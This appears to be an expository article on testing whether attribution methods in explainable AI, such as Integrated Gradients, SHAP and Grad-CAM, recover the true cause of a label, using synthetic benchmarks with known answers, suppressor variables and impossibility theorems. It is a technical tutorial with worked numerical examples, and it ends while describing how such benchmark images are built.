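# Testing whether a model's explanations find the true cause of a label: benchmarks with known answers and their limits

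## What it means for an explanation to find the cause of a label

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that studies why trained models give the answers they do. Most of its methods take a trained model and a single input, such as a photograph, and try to identify what in that input determined the output. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree about the same image. One way to test them is to choose in advance what determines the label of each example in a dataset, train a model on that dataset, and check whether the explanations identify the chosen factor.

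Suppose each image in a dataset shows two handwritten digits side by side, each a 0 or a 1. The label is the left digit. The right digit plays no part in the rule, but the dataset's maker made it match the left digit in nine out of ten images. The left digit is the *data ground truth*, the factor that determines the label under the rule used to make the dataset. The right digit is a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

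A classifier trained on these images may learn to rely on the left digit or on the right one. The right digit alone is enough for 90 per cent accuracy, and if the digits had matched in every image, we could not tell the two models apart by their accuracy. The *model ground truth* is the set of features that change the trained model's output, whether or not they determine the label. Finding these features requires an *intervention*, which means changing one factor while holding the others fixed. For example, we can replace the right-hand 1 with a 0, leave the left digit unchanged, and see whether the output changes.

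An explanation of this classifier can mark either digit, which gives four cases.

| Model uses | Explanation marks | Against the data ground truth | Against the model ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| left digit | left digit | correct | correct |
| left digit | right digit | wrong | wrong |
| right digit | left digit | correct | wrong |
| right digit | right digit | wrong | correct |

The third row causes most of the trouble because the model has learned the shortcut, but the explanation still points at the left digit, which reassures anyone who knows the rule. In the fourth row, the explanation points at a digit unrelated to the label. This is much more useful because it exposes a broken model. A benchmark that checks only for the left digit gives the third row a full score and the fourth a zero. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) makes the same point about photographs, where explanations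 that point outside the object may be the most instructive because they suggest that the classifier uses the background.

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the model ground truth and *plausible* if it looks right to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, using the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. This training more or less ensures that the output is convincing, but nothing guarantees that it has any connection to how the model reached its decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes testing faithfulness as an open problem. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, and the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

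With artificial data an intervention can be exact. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the importance of a component S of an input x as the change in the model's output f when they remove it:

g = f(x) − f(x without S)

Suppose the classifier gives the label "1" a score of 0.95 for an image with two 1s, 0.55 when only the left digit is removed, and 0.80 when only the right digit is removed. The left digit then has importance 0.40 and the right digit 0.15, so the model uses both but relies more on the left. Removing parts one at a time is a good test of the model ground truth, but it is incomplete because it can miss parts the model uses. If a model answers "1" whenever either digit is a 1, removing one of the two doesn't change its answer, so both digits get an importance of zero.

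### The forms an explanation takes

The most common form of explanation is the *attribution map*, which gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the model's output. People usually see it as a heat map over the image. Six methods for producing these maps recur in the literature.

The plain gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures how much the output would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x′, typically all black, fades it step by step into the real image x, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

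IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The resulting values add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is an attractive property. But the factor in front has a side effect on images of white digits on a black background. A black pixel equals the black baseline, so it receives zero whatever the model does, and the map can highlight only the strokes. It will look like a neat tracing of the digit even if the model depends on the gaps between strokes.

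Grad-CAM takes the coarse feature maps from the last convolutional layer of an image network, weights each map by its average gradient, adds them up, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output falls. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, switches off random subsets of them, and fits a linear model to the outputs. That model's weights are the attribution.

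SHAP scores features using the Shapley value from game theory. Features are added to the input one at a time, in every possible order, and each feature's score is the average change in the model's output when it is added. Exact calculation is infeasible for real images, so practical versions approximate it.

All of these need a stand-in for an absent feature, and the choice of stand-in matters. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They trace many disagreements between methods to differences in the baseline, the path from baseline to input, or the way of perturbing the image. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

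The two-digit images show how much this can matter. Suppose the model outputs 1 when the left digit is a 1 and 0 otherwise, ignoring the right digit, and we want to explain its output for an image with two 1s. The expected output is 0.5 when neither digit is known. One version of SHAP fills in a missing digit at random, regardless of the visible one. Revealing the right digit then never changes the expected output, so this version gives the left digit a credit of 0.5 and the right digit 0.

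Another version fills in the missing digit based on what usually appears with the visible one. Revealing a right-hand 1 first now raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, but revealing it second changes nothing. The right digit's credit is therefore the average of 0.4 and 0, or 0.2. The left digit gets the average of 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.3, so two fifths of the total credit goes to the right digit, which the model does not use.

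Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the first version true to the model and the second true to the data. They argue that which to use depends on the application, and that credit scoring and biological discovery, for example, call for different versions. An explanation can be true to the data in their sense without agreeing with the data ground truth. The right-hand digit received its 0.2 through correlation, but it determines neither the label nor the output.

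Sarpong and Commey also distinguish an attribution from a causal effect. Most methods compute a quantity relative to a reference distribution. That quantity equals the effect of an intervention only under assumptions about how the data arose, and papers rarely state those assumptions. Checking whether an explanation has found the cause therefore requires a test from outside the method.

Explanations also come in two forms other than maps over an image. When the input is a set of items with one label for the whole set, an explanation can be a list of *instance scores*, one number per item. When a generative model is available, the explanation can be a picture called a *reconstruction*. A generative model produces or rebuilds images from internal variables called *latent factors*. The explanation method keeps or alters the factors it treats as causes of the answer, then rebuilds the image from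 them. For the two-digit data, a reconstruction might show a crisp left digit beside a grey smear. Both forms can go wrong in the same four ways as a heat map, and a reconstruction is especially easy to find plausible because it shows something recognisable.

### Why ordinary datasets do not contain the answer

A photograph labelled "cow" comes with no record of what makes it a cow picture. The animal is the most likely answer, but a classifier could also use the grass, since cows tend to stand on it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites earlier findings that image classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach and report a herd of sheep in a green, hilly landscape with no sheep in it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) states that on such data we do not know which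 features matter to the model. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers have not agreed on what "attribution" means.

Intervening on a photograph by removing the cow requires putting something in its place. A grey rectangle or a poorly filled-in patch of meadow makes the image unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may change just because the image is unusual. Artificial images avoid this problem because the program that drew the object can redraw the scene without it.

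Another option is to have people outline the relevant part. DFKI, the German research centre for AI, maintains a catalogue of evaluation methods that correctly treats agreement with these outlines as a measure of plausibility, since an outline records what people expect. The catalogue calls agreement with a rule built into artificial data "fidelity", but that name is accurate only if the model learned the rule. According to the catalogue, both kinds of test assume that an accurate model uses the intended reasons. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that even 100 per cent accuracy does not guarantee this, because equally accurate models can use different features.

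The catalogue also repeats advice to test explanations only on examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently. This would make matters worse for the right-digit classifier, because it is correct on exactly the images where the two digits match, and its fault doesn't show on those images.

Knowing which features matter *in general* does not help much either. A statement like "the left digit matters and the right one does not" describes a whole dataset or model, while a map explains one prediction. A model might use the left digit when it is legible and the right digit when the left is smudged. If we judged maps by the general statement, we would then reject a correct map of an image with a smudged left digit.

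Numbers from a benchmark for tables make this concrete. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti take their labels from a function of three inputs, each between 0 and 1:

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2)

The label is positive when the sum exceeds 0.6. By weight, x₁ is the most important input and x₃ the least. But the sine curve is flat near 1 and steep near 0. At a point where x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0.01, lowering x₁ by 0.01 changes the sum by about 0.00006, while lowering x₃ by the same amount changes it by about 0.002, roughly thirty times as much. An explanation of that case that ranked x₃ above x₁ would be right about small changes but would count as an error against a global ranking. This is why the three researchers compute importance separately for each example, using the trained model's output instead of the formula.

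Few benchmarks base their answers on tests of the trained model. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) surveys sixteen image benchmarks with built-in answers. In twelve, the answer is the element whose presence determines the class. Three assign importance values or signs beforehand. Only one, a set of artificial birds called FunnyBirds, obtains the answer by removing parts and measuring the change in the trained model's output. Researchers using most of the others therefore need a separate reason to believe that the model learned what the benchmark's makers intended.

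### Scoring a map against a known region

When the evaluator knows the true region, the most direct score for a map is the *precision* of attribution mass, which is the total attribution inside the region divided by the total over the whole image. Arras and colleagues introduced it as relevance mass accuracy, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the same ratio, computed with a bounding box, as the energy-based pointing game.

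*Recall* is used in two senses. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, count negative attribution inside the true region as false negatives, so their recall is the share of attribution in that region that is positive. A map that leaves half the region at zero can still score 1, because zeros don't count as false negatives. In the everyday sense, recall is how much of the region the map covers, and measuring it requires a threshold above which a cell counts as marked.

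In the *pointing game*, the evaluator checks whether the highest point of the map lies on the object. The score is the share of images where it does. For *intersection over union* (IoU), the evaluator marks the cells above a threshold, then divides the area they share with the true region by the total area the two cover. *AUC-PR* is the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. To draw the curve, the evaluator lowers the threshold from the map's highest value to its lowest and plots the precision of the marked cells against the share of the region they cover. A random ranking of cells has an AUC-PR roughly equal to the share of cells that belong to the region.

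The last two scores treat the map P and the true answer Q as distributions that each sum to 1:

SIM = Σ min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)  KL = Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Pᵢ)

SIM, the similarity score, is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they become more different. Both came to this field from research on where people look in pictures. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) explains how they behave in that research.

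For example, the true region might be the top-left block of four cells in a 4 by 4 grid. A sharp map could put all its attribution on only two of those cells, while a blurred map could cover all four and also the five cells around them.

```
True region      Sharp map              Blurred map
1  1  0  0       .50  .50   0    0      .15  .15  .08   0
1  1  0  0        0    0    0    0      .15  .15  .08   0
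0  0  0  0        0    0    0    0      .08  .08  .08   0
0  0  0  0        0    0    0    0       0    0    0    0
```

The sharp map has a precision of 1.00 because all of its attribution lies inside the region. The blurred map has 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 of its attribution inside and 5 × 0.08 = 0.40 outside, so its precision is 0.60.

To compute SIM, we spread the true answer evenly, at 0.25 per cell, and add up the smaller of the true and mapped values at each cell. The sharp map has 0.50 on each of two cells, but the smaller value at each is 0.25, so its score is 0.50. The blurred map contributes 0.15 at each of four cells, so it now scores higher, at 0.60.

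AUC-PR depends only on how the cells are ranked. In the blurred map, the four true cells have the four highest values, so precision stays at 1 until the whole region is recovered, and the score is 1.00. The sharp map recovers half the region at precision 1. Its other fourteen cells are tied at zero, so recovering the other half means including the whole grid, where precision is 4/16 = 0.25. Summed in steps, the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.63.

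The table adds the other scores, and a flat map that gives every cell the same value.

| Score | Sharp map | Blurred map | Flat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of mass | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| IoU, cells above 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| IoU, cells above 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| AUC-PR | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| SIM | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| KL (lower is better) | about 17 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit 1 time in 4 |

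IoU ranks the maps in the opposite order when the threshold moves from 0 to 0.10. The KL formula divides by the map's value, which is zero on the two missed cells, so the true result is infinite. The figure of 17 comes from avoiding this by adding the tiny constant that Bylinskii and colleagues report for their benchmark, and a different constant would give a different figure. With or without the constant, KL scores a map that stays entirely inside the region far worse than one that contains no information. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023), which applies these scores to attribution maps, notes that KL penalizes very sparse maps heavily.

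We cannot tell from the grid which verdict is right. If the model responds to the whole digit, the sharp map omits part of what the model uses, and SIM's lower score for it is correct. If the model responds only to the top stroke, the sharp map is exactly faithful and the blurred one includes pixels the model doesn't use. Arras and colleagues object to IoU for this reason, since a classifier may well rely on only part of an object. Any score that rewards coverage assumes that the model uses the entire region, and the mask alone cannot support that claim about the model ground truth.

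The effect is just as large with real maps. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) took models of human gaze and derived a separate map from each model for each score. For the model DeepGaze II, the map made for SIM had a SIM of 0.68, while the map made for AUC (the area under a different curve, which plots true against false positives) had a SIM of only 0.46. A ranking of explanation methods on one score therefore partly reflects how well their output format suits that score.

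### What an uninformative map scores

A flat map got 0.25 on several scores above because the region filled a quarter of the grid. In practice, regions vary greatly in size, so raw scores are hard to compare without adjusting for it. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested five attribution methods on eleven image models and three datasets. One of their scores, rank accuracy, selects as many top-ranked pixels as the true region contains and measures the share that fall inside it. A random ranking scores about the fraction of the image that the region covers.

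| Dataset | Region's share of the image | Range of rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 0.29 to 0.46 |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.01 to 0.03 |

A score of 0.03 on the collapsed lungs is about twice chance, while 0.31 on the pets is barely above chance. Neither explanation is good, but ranking them by raw score gives the wrong order, because the score on the pets is about ten times higher.

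Area is only a first estimate of chance, because a network that works on a coarse grid produces maps with coarse blobs even when the blobs carry no information. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, instead measures the chance level by running random maps with the same support through the same thresholding and scoring. The chance level was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the grid. Comparing raw scores would have made this difference in chance level look like a difference between models.

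A method can also do well without examining the image by always pointing at the centre, because photographers tend to put their subject there. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the pointing game, reported that this baseline scored 69.5 per cent on the PASCAL VOC photographs, while one established attribution method scored 68.1 per cent on one of the networks. On the more crowded COCO images, pointing at the centre scored only 27.7 per cent. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a random point succeeded in the pointing game about 60 per cent of the time, because the boxes around the objects covered on average 59 per cent of the image.

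Gaze research has the same problem. Bylinskii and colleagues used SIM, a similarity score, to measure how well different maps matched where a crowd of viewers looked. A fixed blob in the centre of the image scored 0.45, while one person's gaze scored 0.38. One remedy in that field is to take the negative examples from places where people looked in other images, so that a central blob does no better than chance.

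Artificial data can avoid centre bias by placing objects at random, but the two-digit images as described always have the answer on the left. A method that returned the left half of every image, without using a model, would therefore locate the correct digit every time. A map can also score better by tracing ink. If the strokes of each digit fill a tenth of the image, a flat map has a precision of 0.1, and a map that traces both digits evenly has 0.5, even though it does not distinguish the cause from the shortcut. For this reason, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) follows the rule that a map must beat the best trivial control, which is harder than beating a random map.

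### Positive and negative attribution

Many methods return both positive and negative values, where a negative value marks evidence *against* the answer. Most scores need a map without negatives, so the evaluator must first convert or remove them. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of converting raw values into a single positive map and reported the best for each method and score, so their figures are closer to a best case than to what a user who doesn't know the correct explanation would get. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) counts only positive attribution, so its score is undefined for a map that has none.

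Cedro and Chlebus propose a score that keeps the sign of the attribution. It averages the share of positive attribution that lies inside the region and the share of negative attribution that lies outside it. In their tests, the methods with signed output mostly stayed close to 0.5, the level of random allocation. Grad-CAM has no negative values, so it can score at most 0.5, and they give its baseline as 0, which seems too low. An evenly spread positive map would score half the region's share of the image, or about 0.15 on the pet images. Grad-CAM's scores there ranged from 0.155 to 0.225, so most of its apparent success against a baseline of 0 is chance.

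How a method treats sign can also affect which method scores best. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares two versions of one method, one of which lets contributions of opposite sign cancel along the path. That version had the better IoU on every network, but the other did better on a different localisation score.

When attribution maps are used to find shortcuts, the result can depend on how negative values are handled. For example, a model might answer "1" for an image with a 1 on the left and a 0 on the right, but use both digits. A faithful map might assign +0.6 to the left digit and −0.4 to the right, because the 0 pulls the answer down. Using absolute values gives a precision of 0.6, which makes the map look mediocre. Dropping the negative values raises the precision to a perfect 1.0, but removes the map's only evidence of the shortcut.

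## What mathematics says attributions can reveal

The negative value in that example belonged to a shortcut, but a feature that has no correlation with the label can also get a large score, positive or negative. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. It doesn't help predict the label by itself, but it lets a model cancel out noise in another feature.

The smallest example has two features. The label z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Feature one is the label plus a disturbance d, and feature two is the disturbance alone:

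x₁ = z + d  x₂ = d

Let d be −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, independently of z. A model that sees only x₂ can do no better than guess. A model that sees only x₁ knows the answer when x₁ is 3 or −3 and has to guess when it is 1 or −1, so its accuracy is 67 per cent. The best model uses both:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z

This model is right every time, and it depends on x₂ exactly as strongly as on x₁.

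When z = 1 and d = −2, the input is x₁ = −1, x₂ = −2, and the output is 1. The table gives the attributions at this point, with a baseline of zero for Integrated Gradients.

| Method | Feature one | Feature two |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP, missing feature filled in independently | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP, missing feature filled in from the visible one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
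| Pattern (covariance of feature and output) | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and the first version of SHAP give a negative score to x₁, the feature that contains the label, and all the positive credit to x₂, which is pure noise. Both methods are working correctly. If we change x₂ from −2 to 0 and leave x₁ alone, the output drops from 1 to −1 and the answer flips, so x₂ is part of the model ground truth. But x₂ is not part of the data ground truth, because the rule puts z into x₁ only, so no map can match both ground truths.

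Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the attributions for a more general version, in which both features contain Gaussian noise with correlation c, in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The best linear model weights the features in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. In one of their settings (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5) the ratio is 1 to −1.01, so the uninformative feature has slightly more weight. They point out that it can have more than twice the weight of the informative one, so keeping only the top-ranked features does not filter suppressors out.

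Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP all credit the suppressor in the analysis. So do counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that flips the answer. Common checks on explanations miss this error too. One such check is permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values across examples and measures how much worse the model gets. In the two-feature example, shuffling x₂ cuts accuracy from 100 to 67 per cent, so a method that highlights x₂ passes the check.

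The methods that give the suppressor zero all use the training data as well as the model. The pattern in the last row of the table is the simplest. The output equals z, so its covariance is 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. But using the data isn't sufficient, because the second version of SHAP also uses it and still splits the credit evenly.

### Whether an explanation should show a suppressor

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider it an error for an attribution method to give importance to a suppressor. They propose the *statistical association property*, which requires that a feature receive non-zero importance only if it is statistically associated with the label. They argue that people who use attributions to check a model, make scientific discoveries or decide what to change in the world all assume their method has this property, usually without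 noticing. They conclude that researchers should define the problem an explanation is meant to solve before they design a method for it.

In one example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees "age" near the top of the explanation may well conclude that age predicts the disease.

They also state that intervening on the suppressor, in an example equivalent to the one above, would not change the model's output, but this depends on what "intervening" means. If we reset d from −2 to 0 in the process that generates the data, both features change, the input becomes (1, 0) and the output stays at 1. If we edit x₂ alone, the input becomes (−1, 0) and the output flips. We can't dismiss this edited input as unrealistic, because the same process produces it whenever z = −1 and d = 0.

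A natural reply is that an attribution should show every input the model depends on, including suppressors. Chen and colleagues support this for some uses by distinguishing attributions that are true to the model from those that are true to the data. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, apply this distinction to a refused loan, where the applicant needs to know what moved the model's score. Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs the full list of used ones.

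The reply is correct as a claim about the model ground truth, because a faithful map of x₁ − x₂ has to include x₂. But the score does not show what the model uses the feature for. If a hiring model has a non-zero weight on sex, it may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from some other input. Similarly, *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes background pixels that carry information about lighting, which a model can use to correct the brightness of the object. A map that marks the background could therefore come from a model that relies on a shortcut or from one that corrects for lighting. The difference matters when deciding whether to remove the feature, because removing a shortcut makes the model more reliable, while removing x₂ from the example above reduces the model's accuracy by a third.

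The proposed property also has a gap of its own. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, study three features built from independent signals s₁ and s₂ and a disturbance d:

x₁ = s₁ + d  x₂ = s₂ − d  x₃ = d  label = sign of s₁·s₂

Here x₃ is the suppressor. x₁ alone also does not help predict the label, because s₂ is as likely to be positive as negative, and the same is true of x₂. Under a literal reading of the property, none of the three features would be important. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that interacting features need a clearer definition.

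PatternLocal, the method Gjølbye and colleagues propose, fits a linear model around the input and then measures how each feature varies with that model's output among nearby training examples. In their simulation this brought the score of x₃ almost to zero, while LIME, SHAP and the gradient all gave it substantial importance. However, their derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset. In a small enough neighbourhood the three features vary almost independently, so these measurements become proportional to the linear model's weights and the suppressor gets its score back. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to contain the correlation that the method is meant to correct for.

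It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. *XAI-TRIS*, a benchmark of simple shapes on noisy backgrounds, deliberately creates suppressors by smoothing the noise, but *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that the effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### The impossibility theorems

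The model x₁ − x₂ is linear, so its attributions at least describe the model correctly. Dividing each Integrated Gradients score by the feature's distance from the baseline recovers the weights 1 and −1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for neural networks, any method with two properties can fail to describe even the model correctly.

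A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input x and the average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP's baseline is typically the training data instead of a single image.

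A one-pixel image shows the problem. The pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, the baseline is black, and we explain the model's output f at brightness 0.5. With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(0.5) − f(0). The table shows four models, each made of straight lines between the listed points.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.4) | f(0.5) | f(0.6) | Attribution | Output near 0.5 |
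|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | rises |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | falls |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | flat |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | rises |

Models A, B and C have the same attribution but respond to a brighter pixel in three different ways. Models A and D respond identically between 0.4 and 0.6, but D has an attribution of zero. The attribution correctly measures how much the output would change if the pixel went black, which is different from how the output responds to a brighter pixel.

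The general theorem extends this to any number of features. For any model behaviour within some distance of the input, and any number as the attribution, there is a model that has both. The proof requires a baseline that reaches outside that neighbourhood and a family of models that includes piecewise linear functions, which ordinary ReLU networks can represent exactly.

The consequence for users takes the form of a statistical test. Someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether, say, the output rises or falls with a feature. Specificity is the probability of accepting "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when "falls" is true, each taken for the worst model in the family. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

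specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip reaches this limit by scoring 0.5 on both, so no rule for reading the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

A bad worst case would matter little if it were rare, so they also considered an average over simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, an input of x = 1, and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens for about 30 per cent of the models. This figure depends heavily on the baseline, and falls to about 2 per cent with a single baseline input at 0.8.

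Their experiments used ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets, including the handwritten digits of MNIST. They shifted one feature by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted if the output would rise or fall, and whether it identified the features that the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

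For digit images, this test covered only small changes to single pixels. Judging whether a map picks out the correct digit of two requires knowing the effect of removing hundreds of pixels at once. The theorem extends to groups of features, so there is no guarantee for whole digits either, but these experiments did not measure how often maps are wrong at that scale.

The result has three exceptions. One is linear models, as noted above. Another is the gradient when the question is only about sufficiently small changes, since the gradient doesn't depend on a distant baseline. *VARSHAP* (2025) follows a similar idea, proposing a variance-based attribution that stays local.

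The last option is to query the model directly, changing the feature many times at random to see whether the output changes. If we know a limit on how fast the output can change, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1 per cent change in output more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, which makes the approach unworkable for arbitrary changes to a whole photograph. With artificial data, we can avoid this problem by changing one known factor, such as a digit, instead of searching over pixels.

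Strongly correlated features are also hard to rank. In simulations for *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the SHAP ranking of two correlated features with equal effects on the target flipped about half the time. When the effects differed slightly, by 0.10, the order still flipped 48 per cent of the time with one version of SHAP and 34 per cent with another.

### Attribution along a causal graph

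Some researchers handle correlated features by adding the missing information about how the features cause one another. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects. With this graph, the method divides a feature's influence into a direct effect on the output and an indirect effect through the features downstream of it.

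Ordinary Integrated Gradients moves every feature from its baseline to its real value independently. The causal version lets a feature's movement depend on its causes. If α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the attribution of feature i is

Rᵢ = ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ · ∂xᵢ/∂α dα + Σⱼ ∫ ∂F/∂xⱼ · ∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ/dα dα

where the sum covers the features j that i directly causes. In the first term, ∂xᵢ/∂α is only the part of the feature's movement that its own causes don't explain. The second term credits feature i for moving the features downstream.

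In the suppressor example, the graph has an arrow from x₂ to x₁, because the disturbance is part of x₁. At the input (−1, −2), x₂ gets +2 for its direct effect and −2 for its effect through x₁, so its total is 0. x₁ gets 1 for z, the part of it that the disturbance does not explain. The attributions now match the data ground truth, but they do not show that editing x₂ alone would flip the answer.

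To test their method, Michiels and colleagues generated random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features. Features depended on their causes through linear, saturating or interacting functions plus noise. The target was a random linear combination of a fifth of the features, and they trained a lasso regression, a sparse linear model, to predict it. Because they knew the whole process, they could compute the true effect of setting each feature to its actual value instead of its baseline value b:

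effectᵢ = E[F | do(Xᵢ = xᵢ), other roots] − E[F | do(Xᵢ = bᵢ), other roots]

The "do" marks an intervention in the data process, which has downstream effects on the model's output F. Roots are the features with no causes in the graph, and the calculation holds the other roots at their observed values. The score is the rank correlation between the attributions and these effects, averaged over 100 examples and five random graphs of each size.

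On the root features, causal integrated gradients had a nearly perfect correlation. Causal Shapley values, an older and much slower method that also uses the graph, came close behind. Integrated Gradients and the version of SHAP that fills in features from their correlations did considerably worse. Causal integrated gradients also did best on all features together.

A small example from the paper helps to judge this success. Feature one fully determines feature two, and the model adds them. With both features at 1 and a baseline of 0, the numbers are as follows.

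| | Feature one | Feature two |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP, filled in from correlations | 1 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 2 | 0 |
| True effect | 2 | 1 |

Causal integrated gradients gives feature two no credit, although setting it to 0 would lower the output by 1. The score does not penalise this because it compares only rankings, and the ranking is correct. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method concentrates credit on the roots and may undervalue intermediate features.

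The comparison also favours methods that use the graph, because they received the true causal functions and Integrated Gradients received no causal information. This helped only a little, since the methods did nearly as well when they were given only the arrows and learned the functions from the data. Removing or reversing arrows hurt performance more, but adding false ones hardly changed it. Because the explained model was linear, the benchmark does not test for the failures that Bilodeau and colleagues describe. The causal method also fails on the four one-pixel models, because with a single feature it reduces to ordinary Integrated Gradients.

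For images, there is usually no causal graph to supply, because pixels don't cause one another in any useful sense. The graph would have to connect latent factors such as "left digit" and "lighting", and whether data alone can identify those factors is a separate question.

Causal integrated gradients can hide a model's shortcut even when the causal graph is correct. Suppose the maker of the two-digit images drew the left digit first and then copied it to the right in nine images out of ten. The correct graph then has an arrow from the left digit to the right digit. Suppose also that a model reads only the right digit, and that its answer for two 1s is explained against a baseline of two 0s. Switching the left digit from 0 to 1 raises the probability of a right-hand 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, so the method gives the left digit 0.8 of the credit and the right digit 0.2. Most of the credit therefore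 goes to the digit that determines the label, even though the model never uses it. Michiels and colleagues describe their method as true to the data and unsuitable for debugging a model.

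## Experiments on images whose deciding feature is known

The theorems show that attribution maps can be wrong, but not how often they are wrong for networks trained in practice. To measure that, researchers build images whose deciding feature they choose. They have to design the task carefully, because a network can often solve it in a way they did not foresee.

### Building the images

The designer chooses a rule that determines the label from one or a few factors. A program sets position, colour and background at random, so that none of them predicts the label. It also adds distractors, objects that look relevant but play no part in the rule. Without them, a method that only finds objects would get a perfect score. For each image, the program saves a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the deciding feature. Finally, the designer checks that the trained model solves the task on new images,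 because if the model never learned the rule, there is no reason to expect attribution to fall on the mask.

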